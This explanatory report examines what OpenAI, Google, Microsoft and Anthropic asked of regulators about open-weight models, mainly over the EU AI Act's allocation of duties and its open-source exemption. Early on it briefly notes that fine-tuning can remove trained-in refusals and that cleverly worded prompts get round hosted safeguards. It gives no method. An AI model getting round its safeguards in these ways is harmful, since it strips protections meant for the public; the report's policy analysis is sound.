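# What closed AI labs told regulators about open-weight models

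## Open weights, closed labs and how to read a lobbying record

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Other developers keep their weights private and sell access through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Closed labs are companies that offer their strongest models only in this second way. The term refers mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also includes Microsoft as OpenAI's investor and partner.

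As governments drafted rules for AI in the early 2020s, the closed labs wrote to the European Commission, answered US consultations, testified to Congress and took positions on state bills. Many of the proposed rules would also have applied to developers of open-weight models, and critics came to suspect that the labs were using talk of danger to handicap competitors.

### What publication allows and what it makes irreversible

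In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on information policy, published a report on open weights. The first consequence described in its *Background* chapter is customisation. A person who has the weights can fine-tune the model by training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. They can also compress the model to fit a smaller machine or merge it with another model. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Someone can also use these techniques to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, then share the altered copy.

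Once a company has released a model's weights, it also cannot see what users do with them, ban an abusive user or take the model back. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Users can also run the model on their own computers, which lets a hospital or bank keep its data to itself but also lets someone planning a crime escape monitoring.

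A closed lab can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model. NTIA pointed out that users get around these system-level safeguards too, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning through an API. Its discussion of public safety dealt mainly with the risk that a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws. NTIA conceded in that discussion that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited, and did not rule out that those on closed models might add a good deal of protection.

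Some open-weight releases are harder to reverse than others. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal orders. This means of control is weakening. Patience (2026) reported in *Patience on AI* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model published in October 2026, runs on two desktop Macs.

How much any of this matters for policy depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. NTIA's test for marginal risk requires the danger to be greater than that from comparable closed models, from smaller models and non-AI technology, and from weights already in circulation. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It also admitted that researchers mostly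 study models after release, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive too late. A company's warnings to regulators about future models are therefore hard to refute, whether or not they are right.

### Who counts as closed

Of the four companies, only Anthropic fully fits the label "closed lab". Masnick noted in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (July 2026) that the company had so far refused to release any open-weight model.

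OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), they were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the larger one came close to o4-mini, a reasoning model that the company was then selling. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data to produce versions that would not refuse requests. It tested these versions and concluded that even they fell short of the "high" capability level in its own risk framework. The announcement presented open models as a complement to the hosted ones and directed customers who wanted images, built-in tools and close integration to the API. OpenAI released two variants for classifying harmful content that October, according to its *Introducing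 gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it also offers Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images to text. OpenAI has kept its flagship models closed. The launches it lists between July and early November 2026 run from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 and include no open weights.

Google has gone further. It publishes the Gemma family, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes as lightweight models that share technology with Gemini, Google's closed line. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a move to the Apache licence for models of up to 31 billion parameters and reported over 400 million downloads of the family. By August, the count had reached a billion, according to Farabet and Lacombe's *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026). Gemma 4 was still the current generation in late November, judging by Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* documentation.

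Microsoft's contribution is Phi, a series of small models. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a multimodal reasoning model* introduced an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters that reasons about images and text. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026) dates the release to 4 March 2026. Microsoft also rents computing power to customers who run other developers' open models, including gpt-oss, so its interests are not identical to OpenAI's.

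Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, also released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, three days before Muse Spark Open. This report therefore classifies a company by whether its best model is open or closed. By that standard Google and OpenAI remain closed, and Axios observed in *Anthropic's lonely island* in summer 2026 that both still depend on the closed-model business, as Anthropic does. The models that closed labs give away are mostly small or somewhat less capable than the ones they sell. A law that restricted only the most capable open models might exempt Gemma, Phi and gpt-oss but cover a rival's flagship, so a lab's lobbying record could include both support for such a law and sincere praise for openness.

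### Why a seller of access could gain from limits

Once weights are public, any cloud company can host the model, and hosts compete on price. Research by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release, soon catch up, and cost 87% less to run. Customers were slow to switch, and in the study's 2025 data closed models still handled nearly 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models.

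That share has since fallen sharply. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, cites a later OpenRouter snapshot in which open-weight models produced 69.1% of the volume. OpenRouter attracts developers who switch models readily, so the figure overstates the change in the wider economy. But Patience argues that the availability of open models limits what a lab can charge for anything only slightly better, even if open models don't win market share.

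The closed labs' lead over open models has also shortened. In comments collected in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI, which develops open models, estimated that an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 and about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated a gap of a year and a half. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A rule that delayed or prevented such releases would protect the closed labs' prices, whatever the reason for passing it.

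Openness can also be profitable if a firm can wait. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) fitted an economic model to data from Hugging Face and estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, leaving longer-term gains to account for the rest. A company with a large cloud or advertising business can bear those costs more easily than one that depends on selling access to a model. This is a reason to expect Google and Microsoft to ask regulators for different things than Anthropic does.

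### The accusation and its rivals

Critics accuse closed labs of exaggerating the dangers of open weights so that governments will hamper their competitors. On this account, safety rules are a route to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve some of the firms it governs at the public's expense. The accusation can hold even if no one has proposed a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies ever having advocated one, but Masnick complains that the company would forbid the things that make open models good.

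A more mundane reading is that the labs mainly wanted lighter duties for themselves. Rules for powerful models fall first on the companies that make them, so those companies have good reason to want the rules narrower, later or aimed at others. The paper OpenAI gave European officials in 2022, which argued over which systems should count as high-risk, seems to fit this reading. Harm to open-weight developers would then be a side effect, and they might also benefit from some of the lighter rules.

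The labs may also have meant what they said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open weights potentially carry more risk because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can recall a release. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while a defence takes years to deploy. In the same statement, he grants that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield US companies from competition. The Next Web judged Anthropic's position coherent and also "extremely convenient". Both can be true. A person whose fears and financial interests favour the same policy may not know which is motivating them, whereas the labs' requests are documented.

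### What each kind of record can prove

Documents released under freedom-of-information laws are the best evidence of what a company asks for when it doesn't expect the public to find out. EU law gives citizens and residents a right to request documents held by EU institutions, and journalists have used it to obtain companies' submissions and officials' notes of meetings. If a company's private requests differ from its public speeches, these documents are the most likely place to find the difference. They are an incomplete record, because officials may black out passages, many conversations are never written down, and what gets released depends on what someone thought to request.

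Comments on a public consultation are easier to compare, because every company answers the same questions at about the same time. NTIA (2024) opened a consultation on open weights in February 2024 and gave the public thirty days to comment. It asked, among other things, what role government should play in "guiding, supporting, or restricting" their availability. A signed comment proves a company's official position, but the company wrote it knowing that rivals and reporters could read it, so it may be more polished than what its staff said in meetings.

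Legislators can ask follow-up questions during testimony, but executives who endorse "licensing" in hearings have seldom said who would need a licence or for what. Policy papers provide that detail and the reasoning behind it, often before any bill exists, but some represent their authors' research more than a corporate request. Letters on bills are the most exact, because the company names the clause it wants changed.

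Lobbying registers record spending and contacts but little of what lobbyists said. A US filing gives a quarterly sum, the bills and issues the lobbyists worked on, and the bodies they approached. It does not give the side they took, so an entry for a bill could equally reflect support, opposition or a wish to amend one paragraph. Press reports of private talks can supply this missing content, but they often depend on unnamed people who may have their own quarrel with the company. These reports deserve more weight when a document or a second independent source agrees.

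Even a complete lobbying record would not prove that a company influenced a law. The law may match the company's request because legislators heard the same idea from other people.

### Four classes of request

Sorting requests by their effect avoids having to guess at intentions. The examples here are invented.

- **Direct restriction** asks government to forbid or limit the release or use of open-weight models. *A lab urges a ministry to prohibit publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set mark on a biology test.*
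- **A neutral rule with unequal burden** applies to everyone but is harder for open-weight developers to meet. *A lab proposes that every developer must be able to shut down all running copies of its model within a day.* The lab can do so from its own servers, and a developer who has published weights cannot do it at all.
- **Relief for the filer** removes or lightens duties on the company making the request. *A lab asks that the employer who uses a model to screen job applicants, and not the company that trained it, should have to check it for bias.*
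- **Support for openness** asks government to protect or assist open releases. *A lab recommends public funding of computing time for universities that publish their weights.*

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sorted the government's choices in a similar way. It weighed restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them, and recommended against restriction. That scheme covers what a state might do about open models, so it leaves out requests about the filer's own obligations. A single letter can contain all four classes of request, and some requests fall into two. Moving a duty from the model's maker to its deployer, the business that puts the model to use, relieves both the closed lab and the open-weight developer. If the same relief went only to companies that monitor their users, the open-weight developer would keep a duty that its closed rival no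 longer had.

### What the record should contain on each account

| Class of request | If the labs aimed to suppress open rivals | If they mainly wanted lighter duties | If they sincerely feared misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct restriction | Common, and aimed even at models that add little risk | Rare | Limited to the most capable models |
| Neutral rule with unequal burden | Common, with terms that hosted services already meet | Rare, because the rule binds the filer too | Common, with real costs for the filer |
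| Relief for the filer | Drafted so that open-weight developers do not share it | The bulk of the record | Scarce where safety duties are concerned |
| Support for openness | Little beyond general praise | Occasional, where it costs the filer nothing | Steady for weaker models and for those that pass tests |

The second row is the hardest to interpret, because a lab that wants to burden its rivals and a lab that fears catastrophe may both ask for mandatory testing before release, in much the same words. The main ways to tell them apart are whether the lab would have to change its own conduct, whether small developers would be exempt, and whether the lab compares open models with closed ones or only describes something frightening. If a lab sought relief from the same duty it recommends for others, that would count heavily against its sincerity.

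Timing also helps distinguish fear of misuse from commercial motives. A position based on fear of misuse should change with evidence about what models can do, while a commercial one should change when the company's products or competitors change. Two events to check against are OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 and the arrival of Kimi K3 in 2026. The motives may differ between labs, since Google, Microsoft and Anthropic make their money in different ways.

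## Moving duties from model makers to deployers in the EU AI Act

Journalists and campaigners used freedom-of-information requests to obtain several papers that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sent to officials while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Most of these papers are about whether legal duties should fall on the company that made a general-purpose model or on the business (the deployer) that uses it for something dangerous, such as deciding who gets a job.

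### A law about uses meets models with no set use

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and left most others nearly free of rules. High-risk uses lay in between and included hiring, education and law enforcement. A company selling a system for one of these would first have to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system met the law's requirements. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an estimate that 10 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

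GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI was then selling, had no obvious place in this scheme. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article, quoted Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, as saying that such models have no inherent use and that even their creators don't know everything they can do. The Commission at first saw no need to define them. Drafts from the Council, where national governments amend EU laws, soon called them "general purpose AI systems", and the European Parliament later used the term "foundation models".

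The Council considered two opposite ways to assign duties for general-purpose AI systems. Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency in late 2021, proposed an Article 52a under which a general-purpose system carried no duties by itself. Anyone who gave it a high-risk purpose would legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties, whether or not the software was open source. France held the presidency next and deleted that article in May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), imposed duties on the maker of any general-purpose system that "may be used" in a high-risk way, a condition that nearly every capable model meets. The maker would have to manage risks, govern its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. It could assess its own compliance, but would have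 to keep the documentation for ten years and help downstream companies meet their obligations. The definition expressly covered systems released as open-source software.

Supporters of the French approach thought deployers were often the wrong people to give these duties to. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) relayed a warning from ALLAI, which promotes responsible AI, that small businesses might be unable to make somebody else's model meet the high-risk requirements. In April 2023 more than 50 institutions and experts signed an open letter against exempting general-purpose AI. One of them, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, said an exemption would free the companies at the heart of the industry from scrutiny of the choices they make while developing a model.

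Opponents replied that a maker cannot assess a purpose it doesn't know about. They had some support from people who cared chiefly about open models. Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) argued that the Act would cover a model anyway once someone used it in hiring or in a dangerous product, and that extra duties on makers would discourage open releases. (Google is a donor to Brookings, as the article disclosed.)

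The same article noted that customers who can reach a model only through an API cannot examine it, which makes it hard to build a compliant product with it. Open-weight models avoid part of this problem, because a hospital that downloads the weights can test the model itself, though it may know no more about the training data. A law that put all the duties on deployers might therefore have given them a reason to prefer open-weight models, so shifting duties downstream was not obviously bad for open developers.

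### OpenAI's request for a wider exemption

OpenAI set out its position in a seven-page document, *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023, when Perrigo reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI's first request concerned Article 4c of the consolidated draft that the Council of the EU (2022) had circulated in June 2022.

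The first paragraph of Article 4c exempted makers of general-purpose systems from the new duties if their instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses. The second paragraph required good faith and cancelled the exemption if the maker had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The third required any maker that learned of statistically significant misuse to take all necessary measures against it.

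OpenAI believed that it qualified under the first paragraph but feared that the second would disqualify it, because its research on how people might misuse GPT-3 gave it reasons to expect that some would. A company that had done no such research would be in a safer legal position. OpenAI warned that the draft might lead providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks". This is a good objection to the clause, whatever OpenAI's motive for raising it.

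OpenAI proposed deleting the second paragraph and making the exemption depend on three conditions. A provider would have to exclude high-risk uses in its instructions, periodically assess how people might misuse the system, and take "reasonable mitigation measures to address those risks".

These terms would have suited OpenAI. By its own account, it already prohibited most high-risk uses, reviewed sign-ups, monitored customers' applications and looked for misuse. If it continued to do so, it would be exempt from all the duties that Article 4b, the core of the French scheme, placed on model makers. Those duties included documentation and data governance, which have little to do with catching abusive customers. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now, who read the paper at TIME's request, summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

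The seven pages never mention open source, open weights or any developer that publishes its models. OpenAI came closest when it said it understood concerns about "the unregulated release of general purpose AI systems", which could mean open release but could as easily mean any launch without rules. It also said its oversight of customers was "enabled by" offering GPT-3 through an API, which let it review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse, but it drew no conclusion about developers without an API.

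### The three conditions applied to a hosted and a downloadable model

Suppose two companies train identical language models. Company A offers its model through an API, and Company B publishes the weights. Both state in their instructions that nobody may use the model to rank job applicants, but a recruitment agency does so anyway.

| OpenAI's proposed condition | Company A (hosted) | Company B (downloadable) |
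|---|---|---|
| Exclude high-risk uses in the instructions | Meets it with a sentence in the documentation | Meets it in the same way |
| Assess periodically how people might misuse the system | Can study its own traffic, sign-ups and abuse reports | Can run tests and read outside research, but cannot see private use |
| Take reasonable measures against those risks | Can filter requests, close the agency's account and update the model for every customer | Can train in refusals before release and improve the next version, but cannot reach the agency's copy |

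The result depends on the word "reasonable", which OpenAI did not define. If a regulator judged what is reasonable for a developer in Company B's position, careful testing before release, trained refusals and clear documentation could be enough, and both companies would be exempt.

A regulator might instead measure both companies against the best practice in the industry. OpenAI called its own approach "industry-leading" and described its account reviews and monitoring, so an official who had read the white paper could easily have taken these as the standard. Company B would fail that standard because no amount of spending would let it see or stop the agency. It would then owe the duties in Article 4b, including risk management, data governance and documentation. Company A would owe none of them, although it had made the same model and the same agency had broken the same rule.

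OpenAI's amendment would not necessarily have left Company B, the open developer, worse off than the Council's own draft. That draft already required makers to act against misuse they learned about, and OpenAI did not propose changing that paragraph. Brookings had pointed out in August 2022 that open-source developers cannot realistically monitor or prevent misuse after release. The draft's "sufficient reasons" clause could also have denied an exemption to Company A, the closed developer. OpenAI's amendment would have exempted Company A and left Company B roughly where it was, or exempted both if regulators were generous. If only Company A were exempted, Company B would have been at a competitive disadvantage, because it would have carried costs that Company A no longer did.

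The French draft of May 2022 exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from the makers' duties, so any disadvantage would have fallen mainly on large publishers of open weights, such as Meta. It is less clear whether the exemption would have covered a project like Bloom, an open language model built by more than 900 researchers in a collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face.

The idea that OpenAI's wording could have hurt open developers is an inference. OpenAI asked for no new duty on them, and its stated aim was to reward providers that look for misuse. Under the earlier classification, the request is relief for the filer, with a possible unequal burden as a side effect. OpenAI may also not have considered open releases when writing it, since the company was describing its own service.

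The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the negotiating position governments agreed on at the end of that year, did not adopt the wording and kept the "sufficient reasons" clause. But it softened the third paragraph, so that a maker's response to misuse had to be "necessary and proportionate". It also postponed the makers' duties until the Commission had decided how to adapt them to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law took effect to do so.

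### Generated content, safety updates and job adverts

OpenAI's second request concerned an April 2022 draft report by two European Parliament committees. The report proposed adding certain content generators to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. These included systems whose text would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic" and systems that produced misleading audio or video of real people. OpenAI objected that GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E would become inherently high-risk because they could theoretically produce such output. It wanted legislators to rely instead on Article 52, which required disclosure of artificial content, and to amend it if necessary.

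Dropping the clause would have helped open developers as much as OpenAI, but the substitute suited OpenAI better. OpenAI suggested safeguards such as watermarking content or being able to confirm whether an item came from the provider's system. A company that hosts its model can build both into its service, and OpenAI reported that it could already verify images from DALL-E. A developer of open weights can supply a watermarking tool, but a user who runs the model at home may be able to switch it off, and the developer has no record of what the model produced. The effect on open developers would have depended on whether the law treated OpenAI's examples as requirements.

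OpenAI's third request was to exclude safety changes from what the draft Act called a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which triggered a new conformity assessment. The exclusion would apply if the company did not reasonably expect the changes to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. OpenAI gave the example of hate speech filters, which a provider may need to adjust quickly when new social movements change what counts as abusive. It conceded in a footnote that the rule might not affect its general-purpose models, though it could slow applications that OpenAI or its customers built on them.

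The wording of the proposed exception for safety updates again treated open and closed models alike, but the exception was easier for a host to use. OpenAI proposed that a provider whose safety change turned out to do harm should roll it back and pass a new assessment before trying again. A host can restore the earlier version for all its customers, but a developer of open weights cannot recall a faulty file. The Council's text of late 2022 included no exception for safety updates.

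OpenAI also wanted narrower high-risk categories for education and employment. The Commission's text covered systems for recruiting people, "notably for advertising vacancies", and one OpenAI customer used GPT-3 to help write job descriptions. OpenAI argued that such drafting tools posed little risk, as did software that suggests exam questions for a teacher to edit. It agreed that a system should count as high-risk if an employer relied on it as a primary input to a hiring decision, but its proposed wording was arguably narrower. That wording covered systems "intended to make" decisions about a person's suitability, including by screening applications, and a vendor could argue that software that only ranks candidates for a human manager makes no decision.

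This relief depended on how a system was used, so a drafting tool built on downloaded weights would have benefited as much as one built on GPT-3. OpenAI seems to have largely got what it wanted. Leufer told TIME that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Council's November 2022 text contained a similar test, under which a system's classification would depend partly on whether its output was "purely accessory" to the decision.

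Finally, OpenAI asked for quick procedures to add new high-risk uses and remove those that had proved safe. It welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission delete entries from Annex III, and the Council adopted that power, subject to conditions. This is poor evidence that OpenAI influenced the outcome, because the Czech presidency had made its proposal in July, two months before OpenAI wrote its paper.

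### Two meetings and a vote in Parliament

The Commission had already recorded OpenAI's concerns when the company sent the paper. Three OpenAI employees had first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo obtained, they wanted the risk framework clarified. They feared that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk and that more systems would be included in that category by default. An unnamed Commission source with direct knowledge of the contact said that OpenAI, like other large technology companies, had seemed afraid of overregulation. The source added that OpenAI's staff had not explicitly asked for lighter rules or explained what good rules would look like.

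OpenAI's reply to TIME fits this account. A spokesperson said the company had written the paper "at the request of policymakers", to give an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft as it then stood. The spokesperson added that the Act had since changed substantially and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Officials who had left the June meeting unsure what OpenAI wanted would have had reason to ask for such a paper. But their request does not explain why all the comments favoured fewer or lighter duties for the company.

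At another meeting, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. It explained that developers could instruct a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for directions for making dangerous substances. It also stressed "learning by operating", its term for releasing a model and adjusting it based on how people use it. That method depends on a host keeping control of the model. Perrigo's account of the two meetings contains nothing about open models.

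TIME contrasted the private lobbying with the public appeals for regulation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was making in 2023. The white paper was nine months old by then, so OpenAI could have changed its position. Altman's remarks in May 2023 are better evidence that it held both positions at once. That month, he asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models and told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew. He could consistently support some rules and oppose others, but those he opposed were the closest to becoming law.

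Members of Parliament had meanwhile been arguing over the same question. Schyns found that the Greens and the Left had proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The conservative ECR group had proposed a sentence almost identical to Slovenia's discarded article, and the liberal Renew group wanted the original makers to face only rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In March 2023 the two members leading the negotiations suggested a high-risk label for systems that produce complex text without human oversight.

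The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The position did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and it no longer included the clause on deceptive generated content. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who had reviewed OpenAI's paper for TIME.

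OpenAI got the two results it had asked for most clearly, but it did not avoid duties on model makers. A new Article 28b required developers of foundation models to assess foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and other interests. Developers of generative models had further obligations, including disclosing that content was artificial, guarding against illegal output and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making foundation models a separate category.

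Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* pointed out that these duties, set out in Article 28b, also applied to models released under free and open-source licences, although an introductory passage suggested more lenient treatment. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* criticised the binding text as "one size fits all" because it treated a powerful new base model the same as a minor fine-tuned improvement to an old one. The compromise that spared OpenAI the high-risk label thus left open developers with obligations that some of them found harder to meet, until later negotiations produced an exemption for open-source models. The records of OpenAI's lobbying do not show that it asked for open developers to be included.

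### Google and Microsoft

Google had made the same argument as OpenAI earlier and more bluntly. In July 2022 it sent the Commission a paper arguing that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk". According to Schyns, the company said that rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. It also complained that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to their providers. On this view, the companies that adapted a model to a high-risk task would have to comply instead. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, had made a similar case in public that April, at a Google-sponsored conference where two of the Parliament's negotiators appeared.

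Microsoft argued in an open letter to the Czech presidency that nobody could meet high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose" of a tool. Schyns, who quotes the letter, presents it as Microsoft's own, but Perrigo describes it as an industry group's letter that Microsoft co-signed, which makes it weaker evidence of what Microsoft would have written alone. The Software Alliance, a trade body that Microsoft founded, organised another letter urging EU institutions to reject the general-purpose proposals. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign. The SME alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small firms.

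The American government made a similar argument in a paper it sent to the Czech presidency in September 2022. It warned that imposing risk-management duties on every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible. Some EU governments had also told the Council that the Act should not cover such systems. Because so many parties made similar arguments, it's hard to credit any one company with the Council's decision to postpone the duties.

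None of these arguments relies on open models being especially dangerous, and moving duties to deployers would have relieved the makers of open and closed models alike. Downstream businesses would have been worse off, and perhaps so would people who were treated unfairly because of those businesses' products.

The Parliament, Council and Commission held the final negotiations, or trilogues, in the second half of 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes papers that Google and Microsoft gave to member states during these talks. The group obtained the papers from the Swedish government and published them. It calls itself a "research and campaign group" and works to reduce corporate influence over EU policy. Its quotations from company papers are good evidence of what the companies requested, but its account of their motives is a committed opponent's interpretation.

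In early September 2023 Google wrote that the law should cover only "the most capable foundation models", and only when someone deployed them for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft preferred the Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it feared would classify many harmless systems as high-risk. But Microsoft still wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that a company had not placed on the market.

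Microsoft and Google also made some nearly identical requests. Both opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Both wanted to narrow the duty to label artificial content, Microsoft to images, audio and video, and Google to deepfakes. Either version would have excluded text written by chatbots. These changes would also have relieved many developers of open models, but the exemption for models not placed on the market would have helped mainly companies that kept a model in-house, because releasing a model to the public generally gives up that protection.

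In October the two companies disagreed over a proposed top tier of "very capable foundation models". Negotiators were considering requiring providers in this tier to undergo regular checks by outside experts and independent auditors, and to have a strong strategy for reducing risks. The Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that about ten providers would be in this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

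Microsoft circulated an updated position dated 13 October, four days before the idea became public. It argued that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". The Observatory takes the date as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, which is plausible. A few days later Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. It compared the approach to regulating how a manufacturer builds a car when the authorities could crash-test the finished vehicle.

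Microsoft's proposal would have freed the makers of less powerful models from these duties, including most developers of open-weight models and Microsoft itself where its own models were small. It would still have covered those who published the strongest open models, as well as OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion. The proposal is unlikely to have been a plan to hamper open competitors, since it exempted most of them and bound Microsoft's own partner, though the large closed labs could afford audits more easily than a young company that reached the same tier. Google's position would have relieved every developer, open or closed. Google had a clear stake in the outcome because it expected to be in the top tier, or at least would have been by The Future Society's count.

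### Open developers wanted lighter duties too

Meta, which published its Llama models as open weights, lobbied for many of the same changes. It sent member states a 134-page document that set "Meta's suggestion" beside the positions of the three EU institutions for dozens of articles and sub-articles. It opposed the copyright disclosures and the reporting on environmental impact. Meta was as large as the closed labs and would have been in the proposed top tier, so its size, as well as its openness, gave it an interest in light rules.

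Mistral AI's backers went further. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and a co-founding adviser to the company, wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability. The French government had introduced duties for general-purpose systems when it chaired the Council in 2022, but it now found the proposed obligations too strict. It hoped Mistral would build a European rival to ChatGPT.

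Meta and Mistral's supporters asked for much the same relief as closed labs did, so a closed lab's request is weak evidence of hostility to open models. Differences in wording can still change a request's effects, as OpenAI's wording for Article 4c shows. But in late 2023 the strongest resistance to rules for foundation models came from governments protecting their own start-ups. France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of these models at a trilogue meeting that autumn, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out.

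## The EU open-source exemption and who sought to shape it

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, a few weeks after the walkout. The deal kept duties on everyone who makes a general-purpose AI model and added heavier ones for the makers of the most powerful models. It exempted developers who publish a model under an open licence from some of the basic duties, but not from any of the heavier ones.

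### Which duties the exemption lifts

Article 53 of the final Act sets four main duties for the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to regulators on request. It must also give information to businesses that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

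Article 53(2), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lifts the first two duties if the model's licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The developer can keep the training data private. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, counts these two lifted duties. Article 54 lifts a third by exempting qualifying providers based outside the EU from the usual requirement to appoint a representative inside it.

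The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing weights reveals little about the training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page. Under the same recital, an open model counts as transparent enough to be exempt from the other documentation. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because outsiders can run their own tests on the weights but can't learn from them which tests the developer ran or what it found. The waived documentation would have covered both.

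Two terms in the exemption, "open source" and "monetised", were vague enough to lobby over. Orrick noted that the Act doesn't define "open source", which leaves the Commission some flexibility in enforcing it. Recital 103, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, denies the exemption to anything "provided against a price or otherwise monetised", including through technical support or a software platform. On a strict reading, a company such as Mistral AI could give away a model's weights and still lose the exemption if it also sold hosted access to the model.

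### How the threshold of 10^25 operations works

The exemption does not cover models that present what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model presents this risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than the Act presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

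A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 300 billion parameters, it would need about 2.7 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

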